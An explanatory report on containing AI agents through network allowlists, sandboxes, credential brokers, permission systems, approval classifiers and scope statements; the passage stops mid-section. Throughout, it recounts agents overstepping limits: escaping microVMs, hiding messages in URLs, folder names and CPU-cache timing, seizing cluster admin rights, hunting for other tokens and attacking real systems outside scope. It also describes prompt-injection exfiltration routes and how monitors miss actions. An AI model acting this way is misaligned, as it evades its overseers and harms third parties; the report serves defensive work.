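Data can leave through any site that accepts uploads, even if the site never contacts a third party. The connection to the model may have this weakness. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. Claude's code sandbox had restricted network access, but its allowlist included Anthropic's API, which accepted files from any customer with a key. A gateway outside the sandbox can block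 this route by attaching the operator's key to each request, discarding any other key, and forwarding only prompts.

Permitting only requests that read data also leaves agents a way to send data out, because an agent can write it into the web address it requests, which can be thousands of characters long. At 2,000 characters per address, a one-megabyte text file would take about 500 requests, which a monitor might notice, but a stolen access token fits in one. The address must also reach a place where someone can read it, such as a server that somebody else controls or a page that lists recent requests. OpenAI found agents in training that hid notes to each other in addresses stored on a shared index page. After OpenAI restricted requests to Artifactory in early July, agents put their messages in folder names.

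### An allowlist of four domains

Suppose a company wants an agent to upgrade the libraries in its web application. The operator blocks all network access by default and permits four domains, each for a sensible purpose.

| Allowed domain | Purpose | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public package registry | Download libraries | Publish a package from any account |
| Code-hosting site | Read release notes | Post text or files from any account |
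| Cloud provider's storage domain | Fetch one library's data files | Read and write storage rented by any customer |
| Model provider's API | Send prompts | Upload files to any customer's account |

Strangers can open accounts on all four domains, so the list is broader than it looks. The agent can exchange data with anyone who signs up, and it doesn't need its own credential because an outsider can leave one on a page for it to read. The storage domain is probably the worst entry, because somebody added it for one folder but it may serve millions of unrelated customers.

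The operator could configure the proxy to decrypt traffic and permit only particular addresses, such as those of the libraries' release notes. For this task, it is better to block live sites altogether. The company copies the needed library versions, their release notes and the data files to a server that the agent can read but not change. A gateway handles prompts as described above. The sandbox then needs to reach only the server and the gateway, both of which the company controls.

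The drawback is that an upgraded library may need another library that nobody copied. Somebody then has to approve the addition, and the agent needs a way to request it and stop. The copying also has to run on a separate schedule, because a server that fetched missing files whenever the agent asked would again be a live proxy.

### Containers and virtual machines

Network rules do little if the agent can change them, and whether it can depends partly on the kind of sandbox it runs in. A container is a group of programs with a restricted view of the host computer's files, processes and network. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can therefore leave its container and take over the host and its other containers.

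A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a separate program called the hypervisor sits between that kernel and the physical computer. To escape, an agent that breaks the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the simulated devices. The extra kernel uses memory and takes time to start, though lightweight virtual machines called microVMs have reduced both. Containers are adequate for separating trusted programs that might interfere with each other, but a virtual machine is safer for code written by a capable model.

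Containers and virtual machines can also be combined. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes OpenAI's current design as a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The container limits the files and processes a program can use, and the virtual machine limits the damage if the program escapes the container.

Virtual machines can fail too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's strongest models chained several flaws to escape microVMs in the company's October tests. OpenAI then contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source isolation tools, including Kata Containers and gVisor. Patches help only operators who install them, and Green notes that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it did not patch a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

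Two virtual machines on the same physical computer also share its processor. 虎嗅网 describes one of OpenAI's tests in which two agents exchanged messages even though they had no network and no file that both could write to. One agent pushed data out of the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and the other measured how quickly it could read that data. Most of these tests gave the agents a hint about the method, so they don't show how often an agent would think of it unaided. Operators who need strict separation can give each task its own physical machine, which is expensive.

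### Why the network needs its own controls

An agent that takes over its virtual machine can delete any network rule stored there. The controls that blocked an OpenAI agent's direct connection on July 9 held because they were outside the machine it had taken over.

An agent that obtains administrator rights over the cluster (the group of machines its sandbox runs on) can create new routes through the outer boundary, as agents did at OpenAI on July 19. No workload should therefore be able to use the account that changes firewall rules, and no service the agent can reach should hold that account's key.

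Two layers help only to the extent that they fail separately. Suppose each has a 1% chance of containing a usable fault. If the faults are unrelated, both layers fail in one case in 10,000. If both layers use the same configuration file, one wrong line can open both, and the chance that both fail stays close to 1%. Using different software, administrators and rule files costs more and creates more ways to block legitimate work. This separation is most worthwhile for agents that can find new flaws, because a flaw in one product then doesn't open the other.

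### How OpenAI rebuilt its research network

Before the July incident, OpenAI matched network access to the workload, so a research job might have a package mirror, a central web cache or no internet access. This was a reasonable way to balance usefulness and risk, and many companies now do something broadly similar, but the supporting services were its weak point.

OpenAI first responded by pausing a large part of its research, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. A significant number were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

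The new design runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. Outbound connections can go only to approved destinations, and technical controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing the boundary or opening a new path. High-risk jobs get no direct or indirect internet access, but a service can provide cached web content if a task needs it. The same service can provide live pages to other research jobs if OpenAI approves, which it decides case by case.

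OpenAI also isolated, restricted or replaced the shared services that models could still reach. This is probably the most important change for preventing a repeat of what happened in July, because stronger sandboxes alone would have left the package service usable as a relay. The August rules extend isolation to software that only processes a model's output, since a carefully written output could compromise that software too.

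The redesign was incomplete when an agent reached the outside chatbot through DNS in September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers. In October it announced that all frontier training would run without live internet access. To let models practice searching and browsing, OpenAI saves many real web pages and indexes them, so a model can run a search and open the results without leaving the company's network. Researchers already used smaller artificial webs, such as WebArena, to test browser agents. Saved pages can't teach a model much about sites that change in response to its actions, unless somebody also builds a working copy of the site.

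Even this environment isn't fully closed. Constantin reports that OpenAI still needs some outside links for measurements, logs and login checks to run and observe its tests. In one of OpenAI's own attacks on the new system, an agent reached a blocked part of a metrics service, which existed partly to help OpenAI watch the agents, and made the service fetch outside addresses for it. Artifactory had the same weakness.

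OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on these attacks and fixed the flaws they uncovered. It reported that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This is a weaker result than finding no way out, and it means the network's safety depends on the monitoring. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about. The tests gave the attackers a lot of help, which some commentators criticized as unrealistic, but this is appropriate when the purpose is to find flaws.

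OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, includes network limits in a broader plan. A Japanese article about the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), lists three barriers for models in research: a sandbox that narrows their permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's reason is that it can't yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm.

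Under the plan, OpenAI relaxes isolation once a model passes a review and employees begin to use it. The model may then reach the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and from then on it relies more on the model's own behavior, automatic safeguards and monitoring. Most businesses use agents in roughly this way from the first day, so OpenAI's training network doesn't show them how much isolation is practical for them. They can more easily copy its approach to supporting services and independent controls.

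### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic began tightening its network security in April 2026, before its own incidents came to light. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services, and required the rest to verify each other's identity before communicating. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer.

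None of this prevented the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, because they took place on a partner's network and a default block protects only the networks where it is installed. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and asked partners to verify the network settings before each evaluation.

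In August, Anthropic still allowed for cyber tests with internet access if it and its partners could reliably detect and stop runs that went out of scope. On October 9, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension is simple to enforce but makes some abilities harder to measure, because a test on saved pages can't fully show how a model behaves on a live site that changes, blocks the model or rejects its input.

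### Site, page and action limits for browser agents

Many useful browser agents need live websites, often with the user logged in. A list of permitted domains is too coarse for these agents, because they can read an order and cancel it on the same site, sometimes on the same page. An operator needs to set limits at three levels: which sites the agent may open, which pages it may use, and what it may do on each page. On a shopping site, for example, the operator could let an agent view past orders and add items to the basket, but block it from seeing payment settings or making a purchase.

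Enforcing such a policy is difficult because a browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same point on the screen may post a comment today and delete a project after the site changes its layout. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that checks the requests a browser sends to a site instead of the clicks that caused them. Any click that changes something on the site's servers has to produce a request, and requests have a more regular structure than screens.

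The system uses an "agent sitemap" to translate requests into named actions. Websites write basic policies in terms of these actions, and a language model selects and fills in the policies that fit the user's task. If the task is to comment on GitLab issue 745, the system's extension could refuse any request to comment on another issue or change a password. The extension works with different agents because it doesn't depend on how an agent decides what to click.

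In tests, ceLLMate blocked several types of prompt injection, in which text on a page tricks the agent into an unwanted action, and it added negligible delay. It would also block a forbidden action that the agent came up with on its own, because it checks requests regardless of the reason for them. But someone has to write and maintain a sitemap for every website, and the model that selects the policy can choose one that is too broad. The extension also can't tell whether a permitted comment contains something confidential. It seems most practical for a company whose agents use a few important sites.

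Commercial products have used simpler controls. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, users could grant or revoke access site by site, and the agent asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services. OpenAI's Atlas browser, released that October, could run its agent without the user's logins. The agent couldn't download files or install extensions, and it paused on some sensitive sites so the user could watch.

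Running the agent without logins is the strongest of these settings because it removes the access the agent inherits from its user. Asking for confirmation leaves the agent more useful but depends on the user reading later requests as carefully as the first. Site-by-site permission has the same weakness as any allowlist, since an agent with access to a webmail site can email anyone.

OpenAI added internet access to the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, in June 2025 and left it off by default. Users could turn it on for chosen domains and restrict the agent to request types that normally only read data. These limits suit a task that needs online documentation, provided the permitted sites can't be used to pass messages to outsiders.

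### What site owners permit

An operator's allowlist doesn't give an agent the site owner's permission. The oldest way for owners to state what they allow is robots.txt, a text file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which parts of a site. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994 for crawlers, programs that collect pages for search engines. RFC 9309, the 2022 internet standard for the file, specifies that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file can't block anyone, and it has no rule for actions such as placing an order.

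It is also unclear whether robots.txt applies when an agent visits a page at a user's request. By the end of 2025, OpenAI warned in its documentation that the file's rules might not apply to such visits, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, wrote that its program for these visits generally ignored them. Anthropic's equivalent program followed them. The companies that ignore the file reason that the agent stands in for a person with a browser. Site owners can counter that an agent works much faster than a person, doesn't see advertisements in the usual sense, and may do things the person didn't ask for. An operator can configure its own proxy to respect the file, but its agents will then lose access to some pages.

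Website owners who want to treat agents differently first have to recognize them. A browser sends a short description of itself with each request, but any program can send the same description. Digital signatures are more reliable. The agent's developer publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, and the site uses the public key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. A signature proves which service sent a request, but not that the user wanted it or that the action was in scope.

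A website's terms of use can forbid automated access or require agents to identify themselves. In the United States, breaking these terms may be a breach of contract. It may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers, but that depends on more than the terms.

The leading case on users' permission is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2016. Power Ventures logged in to Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court found that this consent might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook told the company in writing to stop. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can turn him away despite the friend's permission. The court also held that violating a site's terms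 of use alone does not create liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), however, the same appeals court found that collecting data from pages open to anyone probably didn't count as access without authorization. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so a site owner may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a user's account. Amazon complained that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and continued after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user. In March 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary order, finding strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court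 paused the order later that month, and neither ruling was a final judgment.

These cases give operators a reason to record the site owner's position on agent access next to each allowlist entry, especially for sites that require a login. If an owner blocks an agent or sends a notice to stop, the operator should remove the site, even if the user has a valid account. The agent also needs to stop trying to reach a site that has blocked it. Otherwise, a persistent agent might change its network address or how it identifies itself and try again, much as Power Ventures did after Facebook blocked it.

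## Limiting credentials, code repositories and internal tools

A firewall can block an agent from reaching a billing service, but if the task requires that service, the firewall can't distinguish reading an invoice from refunding it. The operator then has to limit what the agent does inside the service by restricting the agent's tools and the credentials they use, and by checking each call.

### Five levels of access

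An operator can limit an agent's access at five levels: the list of tools, each tool call, the call's arguments, the data it returns, and delegation to other agents. Suppose a support clerk asks an agent to email customer 4417 their March invoice. The company's tool server offers 40 tools for billing, customer records and email.

This task needs two tools, one that reads invoices and one that sends email. The harness leaves the other 38 out of the prompt. It also refuses any call to them, because a model can guess the name of a tool that isn't in its prompt.

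The harness then checks whether the agent may call a visible tool at this step. For example, it could block emails until the agent has read an invoice, then allow only one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks. By default, these frameworks controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorize each call.

With only these two limits, the agent could still read customer 5000's invoice and email it to a stranger. Limits on the tools' arguments prevent this. The invoice tool accepts only customer 4417 and the month of March, and the email tool accepts only the address in that customer's record. The harness should look up the address itself, since the agent might supply a wrong one.

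An invoice lookup might return the customer's whole record, including bank details and past payments. The tool server should return only the March invoice, because anything in the model's prompt can end up in the email or in a later call.

Finally, the agent may pass the emailing to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for part of the task. The sub-agent needs permission to send one file to one address, but not to read invoices. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. Its harness sets a ceiling on permissions, based on a prediction of what the task needs, before the model sees any text from the repository. An agent that starts a sub-agent must request specific permissions for it within that ceiling.

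Parisel points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access, so operators should also limit the right to approve.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

The agent can act under the clerk's account or under its own. With the clerk's account, it can do anything the clerk can, and the billing service's logs won't show which of them acted. A separate account produces clearer logs, and an administrator can disable it without locking out the clerk. But if the whole support department shares the agent, its account needs enough access for everyone, and a trainee could ask it for records the trainee isn't allowed to open, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. It is probably safest to give the agent its own account and have the service allow an action only if both the agent and the person who requested it have permission.

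*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes how a convenient credential can give an agent more access than its task needs. In its example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository its user can open. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, but it needs only two read-only tools on one repository to summarize that repository's open issues. The paper also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to repositories), which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

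GitHub can instead issue an app a token that expires after an hour and grants only specified permissions on specified repositories. The short lifetime limits the damage if the token leaks and makes it harder for a later agent to reuse a token that an earlier one left behind. It does little to prevent misuse during the task, since an agent can copy a database in minutes. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. If an agent's task is to send an invoice and it finishes in two minutes, a one-hour token remains usable for another 58, so the harness should revoke the token when the task ends.

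Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and, without asking, searched configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons.

Operators can therefore keep keys in a broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds them to the agent's requests, much as a model gateway does. The broker first checks each request against the task's permissions. This check matters because the agent can't copy the key but can still misuse it through any request the broker forwards.

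### Code repositories

A coding agent usually needs to read one repository and write to a branch, which keeps its changes separate from the main version. It rarely needs to read the company's other repositories, change repository settings or create access keys.

Branch protection rules typically block direct changes to the main branch and require passing tests and another person's approval. They have two common gaps. Administrators may be exempt, so an agent using an administrator's account may be exempt too. If the agent has its own account, the developer who gave it the task may be able to approve its changes alone, without the second person the rule was meant to involve.

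Branch protection also takes effect too late to control the build system, which usually runs new code to test it before anyone reviews it. The file that sets the build commands is often in the same repository, where the agent can edit it. Builds of unreviewed branches should therefore use the protected branch's copy of that file and run on machines without deployment keys or access to internal systems. A separate job can hold the deployment keys and start only after approval. The drawback is that tests that rely on a real database will need a substitute for it.

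Deleting a key from the current files leaves it in the repository's earlier versions, where any agent with a full copy can find it. The owner has to revoke the key, because even rewriting the history doesn't remove it from copies that other people hold. The history can also contain the answer to a test of the agent's abilities, so the operator can export the test's files into a new repository with no history. A copy limited to recent versions isn't enough if the agent can download the rest from the server.

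Many developers write an agent's limits in a text file that it reads at the start, such as CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in these files with the permission settings that a harness can enforce. An automatic classifier estimated that the settings could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested the true share was much lower. For instance, permission settings can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't inspect the contents of files. A scanner that searches each change for keys could enforce much of that rule.

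### Policies that administrators write

Setting all these limits by hand would take longer than many of the tasks. Researchers have built systems that automate part of the work by placing an ordinary program between the model and its tools. The systems differ mainly in who writes the policy the program enforces.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning central rules that agents can't change. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and writes rules about the paths between them. SEAgent tracks how information moves during a run, and blocks a call or asks the user if the call would complete a forbidden path. For example, a rule could require the user to confirm any outside email an agent tries to send after reading billing data.

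In tests, SEAgent stopped every attack, including malicious text in tool results, poisoned databases and untrusted agents. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from one another, reduced task success by up to 34%. With several agents working together, SEAgent used over 38% fewer tokens than the baseline and took about as long.

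Causal gating controls which tools the model can see at each step. In the version that Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe, a developer records what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. For risky tools, the developer also names a fact that a trusted step must establish first. The system then searches for the route to the goal with the lowest value of

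number of steps + λ × total risk

where a read-only tool has risk 0, a reversible change 1 and an irreversible one 4. The operator chooses λ. Suppose one route reaches the goal in a single irreversible step and another takes three read-only steps. They cost 1 + 4λ and 3, so the system takes the safer route once λ exceeds 0.5. The model sees only the next tools on the chosen route. In the invoice example, the email tool would stay hidden until a trusted check had confirmed the recipient.

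Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools. They ran 240 attack trials with a scripted agent that obeyed a malicious instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the tools that advanced the task, without regard to risk, reduced the rate to 25%, and the full system reduced it to zero. Tests with seven language models produced the same two rates, partly because a quarter of the attacked tasks contained a dangerous shortcut by design. The full system still completed every task at the default λ of 2, but at 0.5 it failed half the tasks that required a risky action. It used about 17% more tokens than the version without risk labels. It also doesn't check arguments, so an agent could send the wrong file once the email tool became visible.

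### Policies that users approve

Some systems let users decide what an agent can access, because users know what they want done. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets a user grant access to part of an application's data. The application arranges its resources in a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days, and a permission combines part of the tree with an action. Before each call, AC4A works out what access the call needs, subtracts what the user has granted, and permits the call only if nothing remains. If the agent needs to read October 12 to 15 and the user has granted access only to October 12 and 13, AC4A refuses the call.

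The system applies the same permissions to parts of web pages. It covers attacks as well as well-meaning mistakes, such as an agent deleting calendar events when it was looking for free time. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated it on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. They did not measure attack rates, so the demonstrations show that the approach can work but not how often it fails. The system also depends on each application correctly stating which data its functions access.

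*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the user's work by calculating which permissions to request. Many online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without their password. OAuth divides access into "scopes", such as reading mail or sending it. MiniScope uses a solver to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every tool in the agent's plan, treating a scope that permits more tools as more sensitive. It asks the user to approve any scope they haven't already granted, checks every tool call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

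Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests to ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. It added 1–7% to running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. At 60%, confirmation requests may be frequent enough that people stop reading them.

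Choosing the "smallest" set of permissions also requires judgment. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. If an agent could deliver the invoice either by email or through a shared folder, neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse to grant. Scopes usually don't limit whom the agent can email.

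### Policies that a model writes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules about tool names and arguments, such as one that permits email only to a particular customer's address. Conventional software enforces the rules and blocks any tool call that no rule permits.

As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

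A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that the old policy already permitted everything the new one does. A solver checks this by searching for a call that P′ permits and P doesn't. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains malicious instructions. With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. Careful human review reduced the AgentDojo rate to zero, and only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few decisions to make. An older defense did worse on both security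 and task success because it ignored tools' arguments and could only allow or block each tool entirely.

The solver compares each policy with the previous one, but nothing compares the first policy with what the task needs. If the clerk writes, "Use the whole billing system to send 4417 their March invoice," a model that follows the request may write a very broad policy, and any later policy inside it will count as a narrowing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can lead to excessive permissions. The problem may be worse when the instructions come from another agent, which can request more access than a subtask needs without any person reviewing it.

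| Who writes the policy | Typical failure | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | One rule has to fit many tasks | Support agents may email any customer, because some tasks require it |
| User | Grants broad access to avoid interruptions | The clerk approves access to the whole mailbox |
| Model | Treats a loose request as permission | The policy covers every invoice in the billing system |

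The administrator, the user and the model can all help limit an agent's access, with the administrator setting an outer limit that the other two cannot exceed. Progent supports fixed company policies that take precedence over the model's. Noyan proposes a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that narrows access to what the task needs, and bans on certain combinations of permissions.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest that agents should also pay for extra access. In their proposal, called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with little access and leases more from a budget that refills over time. The price rises with the power of the access and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as reading strangers' text, holding private data and publishing. In their example, an agent repairing a build reads the code first and then leases write access for six minutes, which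 uses 93 units in total. Leasing read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. These figures come from a simulation with illustrative settings, and it is not yet known whether real agents would economize this way.

### Approval prompts and automatic reviewers

Many products ask the user to approve each risky action. In its March post, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary ones, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working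 on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous.

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude can read files and edit the project without review, but its other actions go to the classifier. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or tool outputs, which might contain hostile text. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. In March, Anthropic measured how often the classifier wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed actions.

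| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorized: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 simulated data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes auto mode much less disruptive but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to agents that overstep on their own, but it comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A policy-writing model can make the same mistake with a vague request.

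After a refusal, Claude may look for a safer route. Auto mode hands control back to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, so a persistent agent gets more than one chance. If three dangerous attempts each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time, though real attempts are probably not independent.

In the August comparison, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the testers. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having them check what auto mode allowed would have blocked few more. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because the sessions weren't a random sample and people may choose different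 modes for different work. Anthropic also sells the product, though it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

By November 12, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When a parent agent runs in auto mode, that mode overrides a sub-agent's own permission mode, so an operator can't rely on giving the sub-agent a stricter one.

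### When nobody is attacking the agent

Researchers tested most of these permission systems against malicious instructions, but the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly overstepped because they were trying to finish a task.

Enforcement should carry over well, because a check that permits email to only one address works the same way whatever led the agent to try another. MiniScope's security definition lets the adversary choose the model, and AC4A treats the agent as untrusted whatever its intentions. But these guarantees cover only actions that pass through the checker, and an agent with a shell may find a stored key or a software flaw that lets it bypass the checker. Parkinson and colleagues also assume that every action passes through the checker, and they call this the most demanding assumption of their proposal.

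The attack rates probably carry over less well to detours that agents take on their own. SEAgent assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. A malicious instruction often calls for an action unrelated to the task, such as forwarding the inbox to a stranger, which a policy can easily exclude. An agent's own detour serves the task, so it is harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed. Progent's default response to a blocked call includes the advice "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This helps an agent distracted by a hostile email, but it could lead a persistent agent to look for a detour.

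*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use more privilege than they need when no attacker is involved. Each of its 544 scenarios offered six tools that could all do the job, three of which had more privilege than necessary. Six of eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The best models stayed below 10%, but temporary faults such as connection errors made even these models more likely to use one. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

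Telling the agent how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. Privilege information reduced unnecessary use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed escalation until the ordinary tools had failed. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. The best configuration raised the share of scenarios completed without a high-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, still far too low to replace enforcement.

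Enforced limits can make agents less successful and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, which appeared to them as ordinary errors, and the additional failures came mostly from agents that ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions instead of stopping early. An agent that can't tell a deliberate limit from a fault has little reason to stop, so operators who tighten permissions should probably also tell the agent what the limits are and how to report that it can't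 finish.

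## Writing tasks and rewards that keep agents within scope

When an agent can reach more than its operator permits, some of its limits exist only as instructions, and many operators never write them. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents named the systems in scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, examines why Claude Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during AISI's July test. The test's standing prompt, which the report reproduces, included the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and did not mention scope.

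### What a scope statement contains

Anthropic asks outside testers to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt. Operators should also tell the agent what to do if it can't finish within those limits.

- **Targets:** the systems, files and accounts the agent may use, identified by something it can check, such as an address or a ticket number.
- **Permitted actions:** what the agent may do to each target, such as read, edit or run.
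- **Network boundaries:** which destinations the agent may contact, and what it should do if it finds another connection.
- **When blocked:** how to stop, whom to tell and what to report.

A name alone is a poor way to identify a target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business because the business had nearly the same name as the fictional target. A list of permitted addresses would have excluded the real business.

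The statement should also rule out everything it does not list as in scope. In AISI's test, the agent's notes recorded three exclusions, all parts of the simulated network. When AISI later asked Mythos 5 whether the project's maintainer was real, a few of its answers cited the maintainer's absence from the exclusions as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise. This argument was rare, but a list of exclusions makes it easier to make, because no list can name every stranger on the internet.

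Naming the person who can extend the scope also helps. In a wider set of simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that carried out attacks sometimes treated a routine message telling them to continue the task as authorization for the attack. OpenAI's agents took assignments from other agents that had no authority to assign work.

### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the environment, and it was false in all four of Anthropic's incidents. An agent that reads it and then finds a working connection has not been told to leave the connection alone. The agent may also decide, as Mythos 5 did, that the internet it has found is simulated. The instruction not to access the internet applies whether the connection is closed, open or simulated.

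Facts about the environment are still useful because they help an agent recognize a deliberate limit. An operator can pair the fact with an instruction, so that the agent knows what to do if the operator is mistaken: "This sandbox should have no internet connection. If you find one, do not use it, and report it."

The scope statement also needs to cover permission, because Opus 4.7 assumed that any company it could reach had agreed to take part. Task writers can specify that the ability to reach a system doesn't give the agent permission to target it. They can also specify that the limits apply to systems that look simulated, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether they are.

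### A weak prompt and a repaired one

Consider again the company whose coding agent repaired a failing test by publishing a shared library with a borrowed token. Its prompt might have read:

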